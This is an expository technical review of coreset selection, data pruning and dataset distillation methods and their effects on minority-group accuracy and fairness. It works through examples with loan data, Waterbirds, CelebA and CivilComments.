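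GradMatch (2021) minimises the left-hand side directly, which gives it a lower gradient error than CRAIG, according to *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022). It repeatedly adds the record whose gradient best accounts for the part of the full gradient still missing. Gradients for every record take a lot of computation in a large network, so GradMatch uses only those of the last layer and chooses a new subset every few passes over the data, as *KAKURENBO* (2023) describes. Its subsets are not coresets in the strict sense, because they match the gradient only at the current parameters. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) adds that any gain on new data is indirect, because the method only reconstructs the gradient of the training data.

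### Why a bound on the total can miss a group

Suppose a group makes up 2% of the data and its members have the same average loss as everyone else. A subset that contains none of them but represents the others perfectly misses 2% of the total loss, so it passes a test with ε = 5%.

A strict coreset has to pass that test for every classifier, including classifiers that do badly on the missing group. If the group's average loss is r times that of the others, the missing share is

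0.02r / (0.02r + 0.98),

which exceeds 5% once r is above about 2.6. So a strict coreset can omit the group only if no classifier does more than 2.6 times worse on it than on everyone else. That is some protection, but a loose one. With errors as the loss, it would allow an error rate of 13% in the group against 5% elsewhere. For a group of 0.2%, the limit on r is about 26.

Methods that check the match only at the current classifier lack even this protection. CRAIG considers all classifiers, but it sums distances, as k-median does, so a small group whose records are close to the majority's contributes little to the sum. It can also use a member of group A to represent a member of group B with similar features. Random subsets have the same weakness. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports that on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs,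 the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened as random subsets shrank.

### A bound for every group

The stronger condition applies the test to each group separately. Write L_g(w) for the loss summed over the members of group g, and L_{S,g}(w) for the weighted loss of that group's members in the subset. For every group g and every w,

(1 − δ) · L_g(w) ≤ L_{S,g}(w) ≤ (1 + δ) · L_g(w).

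Adding these inequalities over disjoint groups gives the bound on the total, with ε = δ. One way to meet the condition is to build a separate coreset for each group, as Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi did for clustering.

The condition preserves any fairness measure that depends only on each group's loss. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) defines one such measure, bounded group loss, which requires every group's average loss to stay below a set level. A classifier that meets a level ζ on the subset has an average loss of at most ζ/(1 − δ) in every group of the full data. The condition also preserves the worst group's average loss. If a classifier minimises that loss on the subset, its worst-group loss on the full data is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the best achievable, by the same argument that gave this factor for the total loss.

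Ordinary training, however, minimises the total loss, so training on a per-group coreset gives roughly the same classifier as training on the full data, with any gap between the groups intact. The guarantee makes measurements of each group's loss on the subset trustworthy, but reducing the gap still requires using those measurements, by adding a fairness constraint or training for the worst group.

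Equalized odds and demographic parity depend on a classifier's decisions, which the logistic loss constrains only weakly. Suppose a classifier gives every applicant whose true label is "approved" a 51% chance of approval. Its average loss on them is 0.673 and, with a 50% threshold, it approves them all. If it gives them 49% instead, the loss is 0.713, only 6% higher, but it rejects them all. A tolerance of δ = 10% on the loss cannot distinguish the two cases.

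Counting errors instead, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, links the condition to decisions. If it holds for each combination of group and label, a true miss rate of 20% appears on the subset as 18 to 22%. But a bound on ratios is too much to ask here, since any classifier without errors on the subset would need to have none on the full data. A more realistic condition is that, for every classifier and every combination of group and label, the share of people approved in the subset is within δ of the share approved in the full data. If the weights also reproduce the size of each combination, then:

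- Each group's true and false approval rates are off by at most δ, so the gaps in equalized odds are off by at most 2δ.
- A group's overall approval rate is an average of those two rates, weighted by its label rates. It is also off by at most δ, and the gap in demographic parity by at most 2δ.
- Each group's accuracy is off by at most δ, and so is worst-group accuracy.

All of this holds for a classifier trained on the subset, because the condition covers every classifier, including one that an algorithm picks based on the subset.

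A random draw within each combination is enough to achieve it. *On Fair Epsilon Net and Geometric Hitting Set* restates a classical theorem on random samples. For classifiers of VC dimension d and a probability of failure φ, the number of people needed is of order

(1/δ²) · (d · log(d/δ) + log(1/φ)).

The condition does not depend on the size of the combination, so a rare combination needs as many people as a common one. A linear classifier on ten features has d = 11, so for δ = 0.1 the term d/δ² alone comes to 1,100 people per combination. The loan data contain only 50 approved members of group B. A lender with 1,000 records must keep nearly all of them to meet the condition, while a lender with millions can discard most.

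Large neural networks can usually fit any labels on their training examples, so the theorem is not useful for them. The blond-hair classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained was almost perfect on its training photographs in every group, so preserving each group's training loss would not have revealed its failures on new photographs.

### How many people to take from each group

A uniform random sample of 50 from the 1,000 loan applicants contains 2.5 approved members of group B on average. About 7% of such samples contain none, and another 20% contain exactly one.

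The remedy is to draw a fixed number from each combination of group and label, then weight each person by the number of people they stand for:

| | Applicants | Drawn | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 400 | 25 | 16 |
| Refused, group A | 400 | 25 | 16 |
| Approved, group B | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Refused, group B | 150 | 25 | 6 |

The weights add up to 1,000, group B keeps its 20% share, and its approval rate stays at 25%. For any classifier fixed in advance, the weighted loss equals the full loss on average.

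Oversampling makes the estimates for the small group more precise. A proportional subset has 5 approved members of group B, so the standard error of their average loss is 0.45σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. With 25 members, it falls to 0.2σ. But the estimate of the total loss becomes noisier. If losses vary equally in all four combinations, these 100 people give an estimate of the total about as precise as 72 equally weighted people would.

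Giving a small group extra places can also make the total more precise if that group's losses vary more than the others'. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) prove in *Representation Matters* that each group's best weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its losses, an idea that goes back to survey sampling in the 1930s. If the losses of approved members of B had three times the standard deviation of the other groups' losses, the best allocation of 100 places would be about 36, 36, 14 and 14.

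Rolf and colleagues then ask how the allocation affects the trained classifier. They assume that a group's loss falls with the number n_g of its own examples and with the total number n:

loss of group g ≈ a_g · n_g^(−p) + b_g · n^(−q) + c_g.

If π_g is the group's share of the population, the allocation with the lowest average loss gives each group a share of the examples proportional to

(π_g · a_g)^(1/(p+1)).

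With equal a_g and p = 1, each group's share of the training examples should be proportional to the square root of its population share. A group with a fifth of the population should get a third of the training examples, and a group with 2% should get 12.5%. This allocation minimises the average loss over everybody because an extra example helps most in a group that has few. A lender with no particular concern for group B should therefore still oversample it.

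The experiments support part of this. Rolf and colleagues fixed the size of the training set on five datasets and varied the groups' shares. Over a wide middle range of shares, the average loss hardly changed while the losses of individual groups changed considerably, so a user could favour the weaker group with little effect on the average loss. On an image task that separated things that travel by air from those that travel by land, the average loss rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the examples. Reweighting the existing data helped less than starting with a good allocation. It had little effect on census and online-course data, where the classifiers were random forests, and it made predictions of book ratings worse.

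The effect of a group's own examples varied by dataset. On the image task, they explained nearly all of the improvement. On the Adult census data, the total number of examples mattered more than the number of women. The fitted exponent p for women was 0.02, so a hundredfold increase in their number lowers the group's own term by only 8%. The fits were also unstable. Across ten pilot samples of book reviews, the recommended share of history books in a new training set of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%. *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025) cites several other studies in which raising a subgroup's share had little or no effect on its performance.

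### FairCore

*FairCore*, an algorithm by Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, combines bounds for each group with deliberate allocation. It was presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It is probably a workshop paper rather than one from the main programme, since its subject fits the call for papers of Global South ML (2026), an ICML workshop for submissions of up to four pages.

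Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove a lower bound for coresets built on a global objective such as the total loss. With m chosen points, the excess risk of group j, meaning its loss beyond the best achievable, is at least of order

σⱼ² · ρⱼ/m, where ρⱼ = n/nⱼ.

The ratio m/ρⱼ is the number of group j's members in a proportional subset, so the bound is the variance of an average over that many people. For group B and a subset of 100, the bound is σ²/20.

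This is plausible for a method that picks points from each group roughly in proportion to its size, but it cannot hold for every global objective without further assumptions. Importance sampling, for example, picks more than a proportional number of points from a small group that lies apart from the rest. When groups follow the same rule, examples from one also help train the classifier for the others. This is the case a_g = 0 in the model of Rolf and colleagues, where a group's loss depends on the total number of examples and not on how many come from that group.

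The algorithm itself keeps the total loss within ε and each group's loss within δ, using

O((k · d/δ²) · log(kB/δ))

points for k groups and a loss class of VC dimension d. (B is probably an upper limit on the loss.) Apart from logarithms, this is what the classical theorem gives for a plain random draw of d/δ² people from each group. Any advantage over such a draw must therefore come from constants or from the choice of points within groups.

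Bukkapatnam and colleagues also prove that the size is optimal in k and δ in the worst case. Easy cases need far fewer points. For example, if the classifier is a threshold on a single feature, we can sort each group by that feature and keep 20 evenly spaced people. The share of them below any threshold is then within 5 percentage points of the share in the full group, whereas 1/δ² is 400 for δ = 0.05.

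The experiments used three language benchmarks: AmericasNLP for Indigenous languages of the Americas, MasakhaNER 2.0 for African languages and IndicGLUE for Indian languages. With a tenth of the training data, FairCore raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14.2 percentage points over random sampling and up to 6.5 over GradMatch, the strongest competitor. Average accuracy showed no statistically significant fall over five runs. But with five runs, a paired test detects only an average drop of more than about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the paired differences, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

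Both headline figures are best cases. A comparison with a random sample that takes the same number from each group would be more informative, because that sample has the same kind of guarantee. Language data also favour the method, because a classifier probably learns less about one language from sentences in another than it learns about women from census records of men. The gains may therefore be smaller on loan or income data.

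### Coresets for fair regression

Another approach preserves the fairness constraint along with the loss. In fair regression, the model predicts a number, such as a risk score, and statistical parity requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. *On Coresets For Fair Regression*, by Chhaya, Dasgupta and colleagues, gives what they believe is the first coreset for this problem. The coreset keeps the loss within a factor of 1 ± ε and the constraint within a small additive error. An additive error makes sense because the constraint compares shares whose difference may be zero, and a relative bound would allow no error in that case.

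The later version, *On Coresets for Fair Regression and Individually Fair Clustering* (2022), samples each point with a probability that combines its sensitivity with a term chosen for the constraint. Sensitivity alone would not be enough, because it measures a person's effect on the total cost, while the constraint gives a group of 20 as much influence as a group of 800. A natural choice for the extra term is one divided by the size of the person's group. These terms add up to 1 over each group, and so to the number of groups, ℓ, over everybody. That would fit the coreset's size, which grows linearly with ℓ and as d · log d with the number of features d.

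The guarantee is useful for solving the constrained problem on the coreset, because a model that meets the constraint there nearly meets it on the full data. The guarantee does not ensure parity for an ordinary regression trained on the same points.

All these methods need to know the group of every person in the training data, and lenders often do not record ethnicity. Balancing by deletion also wastes data, because equal numbers in all four combinations of the loan records would leave 200 of the 1,000 applicants. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) instead find and remove only the small number of training examples that drive a model's failures on minority groups.

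## How common selection methods affect minority groups

Most people who shrink a dataset to train a neural network use methods that lack a guarantee for every group like the one Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove. They score each training example, usually by difficulty, and keep one part of the ranking. The scores ignore group membership, so the number of minority examples kept depends on where they fall in the ranking.

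### Scores and selection rules

Some scores come from training. An analyst trains a preliminary network on the full data, often for only a few passes, and records how it handles each example:

- EL2N is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Suppose the network gives a loan applicant a 30% chance of approval. If the record shows an approval, the difference is (0.3 − 1, 0.7 − 0) and EL2N is 0.99. If it shows a refusal, EL2N is 0.42.
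- Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the network is evenly split. It ignores the label, so the same applicant scores 0.61 either way.
- The forgetting score counts how often the network gets an example right and later gets it wrong again.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced EL2N in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) and found that it ranks examples much as the forgetting score does.

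Other scores use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes for an image or a text. Similar inputs get similar numbers. One score is the distance from an example's embedding to the nearest k-means centre, and another is the distance to the centre of the example's own class. A large distance means the example is unusual.

The analyst then keeps the examples with the highest scores (the hardest), the lowest scores (the easiest), or scores nearest the median. A stratified rule groups the examples into bins by score and samples at random from each bin. Analysts have traditionally kept the hardest examples, on the grounds that easy ones repeat what the network has already learned.

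### Where a small group falls in the ranking

Suppose that early in training on the loan records a network has learned nothing except the two approval rates, 50% in group A and 25% in group B. The EL2N scores are then:

| | Applicants | EL2N |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group B | 50 | 1.06 |
| Group A, approved or refused | 800 | 0.71 |
| Refused, group B | 150 | 0.35 |

A subset of the hardest 50 approved and hardest 50 refused applicants contains 50 approvals from B and 50 refusals from A. A subset of the easiest 50 of each contains 50 approvals from A and 50 refusals from B. The first subset reverses the lender's pattern, and the second exaggerates it. A real network also uses income and debts, so real subsets are less extreme, but experiments show both tendencies.

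### Ten datasets with misleading shortcuts

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, by Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, was the first large study of how selection methods affect minority groups. It used ten datasets in which some irrelevant feature predicts the label. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Each combination of label and feature is a group, and the mismatched combinations, such as waterbirds in front of land, are the minorities.

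Only two of the ten datasets have groups that concern people. In CelebA, the celebrity photographs from the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the label is blond or non-blond hair and the irrelevant feature is recorded sex. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, the label is toxic or neutral and the irrelevant feature is whether the comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion). Comments about men are therefore grouped with comments about Muslims, and the grouping does not consider who wrote them. The other eight datasets use backgrounds, objects in the picture, the colours of digits, or words such as "no" and "never".

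Dharmasiri and colleagues combined five scores (three from training and two from embeddings) with the four selection rules, and compared the results with a random draw. They also drew random subsets with equal numbers from every group, as far as the group sizes allowed. Unlike the other methods, this requires group labels. All the subsets had equal numbers from each class where possible, and the networks were pretrained on other images or texts.

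They measured the strength of the shortcut in each subset by its bias level:

bias level = max over y and a of P(a | y) / P(a),

where y is a class and a is a value of the irrelevant feature. In the loan data, group B makes up 20% of all applicants and 27.3% of the refused ones, which gives 1.36. No other pair has a higher ratio, so the bias level is 1.36. A value of 1 would mean that the feature and the label are unrelated.

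The bias level depends on the class mix. The full Waterbirds dataset has a bias level of 3.67, but a random subset with equal classes has only 1.87, although about 95% of the waterbirds are still in front of water. The bias level also doesn't reflect the direction of the bias, so the two loan subsets above both have a bias level of 2, even though one reverses the lender's pattern and the other exaggerates it.

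Scores computed during training found the mismatched examples better than embedding distances did. Ranking the Waterbirds pictures by forgetting score gives an average precision of 23.9% for mismatched pictures, compared with 4.7% for a random order. (Average precision is high when the mismatched pictures are near the top of the ranking.) Embedding distances did little better than chance on the more realistic datasets, including CivilComments. The selection rule therefore affects the bias level much more when the scores come from training than when they come from embeddings. On a set of car photographs with misleading objects, a 10% subset had a bias level of 1.54 if it held the hardest examples by EL2N, 2.0 if it held the easiest, and 1.92 if it was random. With k-means distances, all the rules gave 1.92 or 1.93.

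Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that embedding scores are less likely to make a bias worse by accident. But in their extended results, the two kinds of score pick up about equally strong signals on CelebA, one of the two datasets about people.

### High averages on easy subsets

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds pictures and wrong on every one whose background doesn't match the bird. Average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, would hardly show this failure. Training on the easiest 5% of the pictures, as ranked by EL2N, comes close to producing this classifier, with 94.8% average accuracy and 24.8% in the worst group. On coloured digits, training on the easiest 40% gave 98.4% on average and 0% in the worst group. Easy examples are those a network learns early, and the shortcut works on most of them.

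Small random subsets have a milder form of the same problem. A random 5% subset of CelebA with equal numbers from each class contains about 230 of the 1,387 blond men, and a classifier trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% and an average accuracy of 94.8%.

### Less biased subsets and worse classifiers

Selecting the hardest examples by EL2N consistently gave lower bias levels than selecting the easiest, but the bias level did not determine worst-group accuracy. On a 10% subset of Waterbirds, a classifier trained on the hardest examples reached 68.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 40.5% for a random subset. On a 5% subset, it reached 31.9%, compared with 44.7% for a random subset.

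The most striking failure was on CivilComments. Training on the hardest 10% of the comments, with equal numbers of toxic and neutral ones, produced a classifier with an average accuracy of 10%, when guessing would give 50%. The loan example suggests that this happens because the hardest toxic comments look harmless and the hardest neutral ones look toxic, so a network that fits them learns the rule backwards. The hardest 10% of MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three classes, gave 19.5%, also well below the 33% expected from guessing.

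Liu and Han found similar collapses on data without a known shortcut. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained on the 5% of examples that EL2N scored as hardest reached 15.0% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5%. On retina scans with four classes, EL2N gave 27.7%, barely better than guessing, while random subsets came within a percentage point of the accuracy from training on all the data. Their main experiments scored the examples after one pass through the training data, but scoring after 20 passes still left EL2N 26 to 30 points behind random selection on CIFAR-10.

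*Data Diet* notes that the examples scored as hardest are often noisy, and mislabelled ones score high because the network disagrees with the label. These examples do little harm in a large subset with many good examples, but they can make up most of a small one.

To separate the two effects, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only which examples they took. On Waterbirds and the car photographs, balanced subsets of each group's hardest examples did as badly as balanced random subsets or worse. The bias levels were identical, so the difference came from the choice of examples. A group's hardest examples may represent it poorly because they can include blurred pictures, birds half out of the frame and wrong labels. In the terms of the previous section, such a subset has the right number of examples from each group but gives a wrong estimate of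 each group's loss.

Excluding the highest-scoring 3% of examples, or selecting examples closer to the median score, raised worst-group accuracy in many of the cases where selecting the hardest examples had failed. It also raised the bias level, which sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy. With 10% of Waterbirds selected, the middle-scoring examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%, about 21 points lower than the hardest examples did.

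### The two datasets about people

With 40% of the data selected, choosing the hardest examples by EL2N gave the highest worst-group accuracy of the eight score-based choices on six of the ten datasets, including one tie. CelebA and CivilComments were not among the six. Each table cell below shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Subset of 40% | CelebA | CivilComments |
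|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.9 / 93.4 | 77.4 / 88.8 |
| Random, equal groups where possible | 71.1 / 92.6 | 72.0 / 89.6 |
| EL2N, hardest | 38.3 / 94.9 | 63.0 / 84.3 |
| EL2N, stratified | 47.8 / 95.1 | 51.7 / 91.8 |
| EL2N, middle | 68.9 / 93.2 | 63.9 / 80.5 |
| EL2N, easiest | 79.0 / 88.0 | 43.2 / 68.1 |
| k-means distance, hardest | 41.7 / 94.4 | 77.8 / 87.7 |
| k-means distance, stratified | 66.1 / 92.6 | 78.4 / 88.3 |
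| k-means distance, middle | 63.3 / 94.4 | 70.3 / 90.4 |
| k-means distance, easiest | 78.9 / 88.8 | 79.3 / 86.0 |

Dharmasiri and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average accuracy is at least 10 points below that of the random subset. The only such result in this table came from training on the CivilComments examples that EL2N ranks as easiest, which lowered average accuracy by almost 21 points. Many users would accept the result of training on the easiest CelebA photographs, which lowered average accuracy by 5.4 points but raised worst-group accuracy by 20.

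For analysts without group labels, the paper recommends taking the hardest examples and making the subset large enough that average accuracy at least matches that of a random subset of the same size. On CelebA at 40%, the hardest examples pass this test, with average accuracy of 94.9% against 93.4% for a random subset, but they have the lowest worst-group accuracy of any method at that size. On CivilComments at 40% they fail the test, so an analyst would correctly reject them. At 60% they pass on both datasets, yet worst-group accuracy is much lower than with a random subset, at 61.1% against 73.3% on CelebA and 55.4% against 72.4% on CivilComments. The advice works on the dataset of birds and backgrounds, but on the two datasets about people it can lead analysts to accept a subset with poor worst-group accuracy.

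Class balancing probably explains part of the CelebA result. A 40% subset has about 65,000 photographs, so balancing the classes would take about 32,500 photographs of blond people. The training data have only about 24,000, so every 40% subset includes all of them, including those of blond men. The selection rules differ only in which non-blond people they keep. The hardest non-blond examples are presumably people with light brown hair whom the network nearly classified as blond. Training on them makes the classifier label fewer people blond. This barely lowers average accuracy, because 85% of the people are not blond, but it greatly lowers accuracy on blond men. The easiest non-blond examples are people with plainly dark hair, and a classifier trained on them labels more people blond. That would explain why keeping the easiest examples gives high worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy.

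The same arithmetic gives an idea of how noisy the results are. At subset sizes of 40% and 60%, the random and group-balanced CelebA subsets are nearly the same in make-up. Both contain every blond person, and women are about 52% of the rest in the random subset and 50% in the balanced one. Yet the balanced subset's worst-group accuracy is 12 points higher at 40% and 17 points lower at 60%. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, and almost all the worst-group figures are multiples of 1/180, which suggests a single training run for each. So differences of 10 or 15 points in the CelebA column mean little. The gap between the hardest and easiest examples by EL2N is better established, because the easiest did better at all four sizes with published figures, by 10 to 41 points.

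The random subsets also have an advantage over ordinary training because their classes are closer in size. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that ordinary training on the full data reached worst-group accuracies of 47.2% on CelebA and 57.1% on CivilComments, with average accuracies of 95.6% and 92.3%. The 40% random subsets reached worst-group accuracies of 58.9% and 77.4%. The comparison is rough because the training procedures differ, but on CivilComments a fairly plain random draw seems to have raised worst-group accuracy more than any EL2N rule did.

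### Random subsets with equal groups

When group labels are available, an analyst can draw the same number of examples at random from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for this method and for a random draw that balances only the classes.

| Size | Waterbirds, random | Waterbirds, equal groups | CelebA, random | CelebA, equal groups | CivilComments, random | CivilComments, equal groups |
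|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.7 | 89.0 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 66.6 | 75.0 |
| 10% | 40.5 | 88.6 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 72.2 |
| 40% | 58.2 | 83.3 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 77.4 | 72.0 |
| 60% | 67.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 56.7 | 72.4 | 70.8 |

When the subset is 5% of the data, selecting equal numbers from each group beats random selection on all ten datasets in the study. This advantage shrinks as the subset grows, and on Waterbirds the balanced method itself gets worse. A 5% subset of Waterbirds has 240 images, or 60 per group, and the smallest group has 56, so the groups are almost perfectly balanced. A 60% subset has 2,877 images, but still only 56 from the smallest group. Increasing the subset from 5% to 60% raised average accuracy from 92.2% to 98.0% but lowered worst-group accuracy by 11 points.

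The documentation of *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library, cites a 2024 study in which adapting a pretrained model on a small balanced dataset made it more robust than adapting it on a large unbalanced one. It also cites a 2020 finding that, in networks large enough to fit every training example, discarding majority examples lowered the minority's error rate, while giving minority examples larger weights did not. This fits the earlier point that weights hardly affect a network with practically zero loss, and it is a reason to prefer balanced subsets to weighted ones for such networks.

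On CivilComments, balancing the groups helped only at the smallest subset size. There was little to correct because the shortcut in this dataset, the link between identity mentions and toxicity, is weak. About 58% of the toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 38% of the neutral ones.

These subsets did not save training time, because Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant. A network trained on 2% of the data therefore saw each example 50 times as often. The networks had also already learned general features from other data. Without that earlier training, 240 pictures would probably not be enough for them to learn to recognise birds.

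Wilson and colleagues tested a simplified version of the comparison on coloured digits, where 99% of the examples had the colour typical of their digit. Balanced subsets improved performance on digits in unusual colours. When there were too few of these digits to fill the quota, the researchers added altered copies, so the larger balanced subsets were partly synthetic. They also warn that aggressive pruning may amplify bias.

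### Quotas that follow the error rate

Some groups are harder to classify than others, so selecting equal numbers from each is not always the right target. Pukowski (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *Hardness-aware learning* that accuracy differs between classes even in perfectly balanced datasets. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) instead sets quotas according to difficulty. It works with classes, such as types of object, and treats groups as an extension.

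Vysogorets and colleagues first tested existing methods, including Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the examples whose predicted probability varies most during training. Wilson and colleagues cite this method as proof that a quarter of ImageNet can be removed with no loss of accuracy. Vysogorets and colleagues found that it arguably had the best average accuracy on ImageNet but did very poorly on the worst class. When it cut CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes completely, mostly those that already had low accuracy.

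In a simple model, the error on the worst-classified class is lowest when the training data contain two hard examples for every easy one. Two equally common classes lie on a line, the easy one centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the hard one at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold with the fewest errors overall misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. A threshold at −1/3 is 1.33 standard deviations from both centres, so it misclassifies 9.1% of each class, and any other threshold would do worse on one of them. The easy class is twice as dense as the hard one at that point. Doubling the share of hard examples relative to easy ones makes the densities equal there, so ordinary training settles on that threshold.

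In this model, keeping the hardest examples does not help because it barely moves the threshold. Removing points near the class centres deletes more of the easy class, which is more tightly packed, so the class mix moves in the right direction. But the points near the threshold all remain, and they determine where it goes. Deleting points at random within each class, in the same proportions, does move the threshold.

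DRoP therefore draws at random within each class, keeping a share of the class proportional to its error rate. To measure the error rates, an analyst trains a network on the full data and tests it on separate validation data. If the same method were used on groups in the loan data, with error rates of 10% in A and 25% in B, a subset of 500 would contain 308 people from A and 192 from B. For a subset of 600, B's proportional share would exceed the 200 people in the group, so the method keeps all 200 and takes 400 from A.

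With half of CIFAR-100, the method raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered average performance by just under 6%. Weighting the loss by class error rates on the full data raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points. Keeping the scores' own class proportions but drawing at random within each class also beat the original scores, so both the quotas and the random draw seem to matter. The worst-class figures are noisy because half the test images were used for validation, leaving only 50 per class for testing.

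Vysogorets and colleagues report one experiment on groups, using Waterbirds, in which DRoP matched several methods that are more elaborate and train on all the data. They say the effect of pruning on groups needs more study. Because DRoP draws at random within each group, it would also leave the lender's gap in approval rates unchanged.

### Gender and other attributes in text

An earlier method scores examples for their effect on fairness instead of their difficulty. *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022) applies it to classifiers for sexist and toxic comments. A common remedy for gender bias is to add a copy of every training text with the gender words swapped and the label unchanged, which doubles the data. For example, "he explained the situation to her" also appears as "she explained the situation to him". The method scores each text by the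 length of the difference between the network's outputs for the two versions, so texts without gender words score zero. It keeps the swapped texts with the highest scores and a random share of the originals.

On three datasets of comments, the classifiers had better demographic parity than those trained on the fully doubled data, and lost at most 3% in AUC compared with ordinary training. They were trained on no more than half of the doubled data, which can still be as many texts as the original dataset. Demographic parity here means that the rate of positive predictions stays the same when the gender words change, measured on artificial sentences. This is narrower than comparing real groups of people.

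Barham's (2026) master's thesis, *The Effect of Coresets on Demographic Bias in Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, compared four ways of choosing 25% of the data for five text models on three datasets. Accuracy gaps between demographic groups changed noticeably, growing or shrinking depending on the dataset and the attribute. k-center selection, and a hybrid of it with active learning, most often gave a good balance between high accuracy and small gaps. This is minor evidence, but it is consistent with the larger study's finding that no selection rule is reliably good for minorities.

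Some researchers look for harmful training examples and remove them. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a small number of examples cause most of a network's reliance on a shortcut, and that deleting them reduces this reliance. This approach is similar to that of Jain and colleagues in the previous section and nearly the opposite of keeping the hardest examples.

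All these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct. If a lender refused creditworthy members of group B out of prejudice, those records may look like hard examples, and a rule that favours hard examples will keep them. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by learning a weight for every example along with the classifier. The method estimates the classifier and weights separately for each group and pulls the estimates towards a common centre. The paper reports better fairness and accuracy than rival methods on benchmark datasets. The method needs a small reference set whose labels do not depend on the sensitive attribute. For loans, someone would have to establish which refused applicants would have repaid loans they never received.

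## Synthetic training sets and the limits of equal group weights

The subsets in the previous section consisted of real examples, but dataset distillation learns a few synthetic examples that stand in for a large training set. An optimiser typically starts from a few real images per class and changes their pixels until training on them has nearly the same effect as training on the full set. With ten images for each of ten classes, 100 images replace 60,000. Fair Wasserstein Coresets also creates synthetic points, but it keeps them close to the data, whereas distillation tries to reproduce the data's effect on a neural network.

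### Matching gradients or average features

A network trained on the ideal synthetic set would have the lowest loss on the full data. Finding that set directly would mean retraining a network after every change to the images, so most methods match something simpler. One option is to match gradients, as CRAIG and GradMatch do by choosing and weighting real records. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) describes how distillation instead updates the synthetic images to bring their gradients close to the real ones, comparing the average gradients of each class separately.

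Distribution matching (DM) instead compares the averages of features, the numbers that a network with random weights computes for each image. According to *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022), gradient matching also amounts to matching average local features, with more weight on those that affect the loss most.

Both approaches minimise the same kind of sum over the classes y:

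Σ_y D(real average for class y, synthetic average for class y),

where D is a measure of distance.

A synthetic image may blend many people, so it may not belong to any group. Without group labels, we can't count the groups in the subset or compare their label rates, and a later fairness constraint that needs those labels is hard to apply. Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues give this as a reason to build fairness into the distillation itself in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (ICML 2026).

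### How the pooled average neglects a small group

The real average for a class pools all its groups. Let Φ_a be the average for group a and π_a the group's share of the class. The pooled average is Σ π_a · Φ_a, and under squared distance it is the point that the synthetic average moves towards. The error left for group a is

Φ_a − Σ_b π_b · Φ_b = Σ_{b≠a} π_b · (Φ_a − Φ_b).

With two groups, this is the other group's share times the distance between the groups. A group is badly represented only if it is both small and far from the rest. Suppose the groups make up 90% and 10% of a class and their averages lie at 0 and 10:

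| Target | Position | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Equal group weights | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The groups' shares would not matter if both averages were at 0, and the pooled average would already be at 5 if the groups were the same size.

Equal weights raise the squared error, averaged over everyone in the class, from 9 to 25. If the two groups were equally common where the classifier is used, equal weights would lower it from 41 to 25. So the better target depends partly on the population the classifier will be used on.

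The calculation also gives little information about individual images. Nine images at 0 and one at 10 average 1, and so do ten images at 1, but only the first set contains an example of the smaller group. Methods that match averages over many random networks rule out some of these alternatives, since each network computes different features. Still, the error in the average only roughly predicts how the classifier will treat each group.

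### FairDD and COBRA

Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *FairDD*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, replace the single distance for each class with one distance per group and add them up:

Σ_y Σ_a D(real average for group a in class y, synthetic average for class y).

Every group counts equally, whatever its size. With squared distance, the minimum is at the plain mean of the group averages, which is 5 for two groups at 0 and 10. Zhou and colleagues say the same of absolute differences, but the minimum there is at a median. Every point between 0 and 10 gives the same sum of absolute differences, so minimizing it does not favor a synthetic average in the middle.

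COBRA, the method of Moslemi and colleagues, combines the group averages into one target, called a barycentre, and then matches the synthetic average to it. The barycentre is the point with the smallest total distance to the group averages, with every group weighted equally. For squared distance, it is their plain mean.

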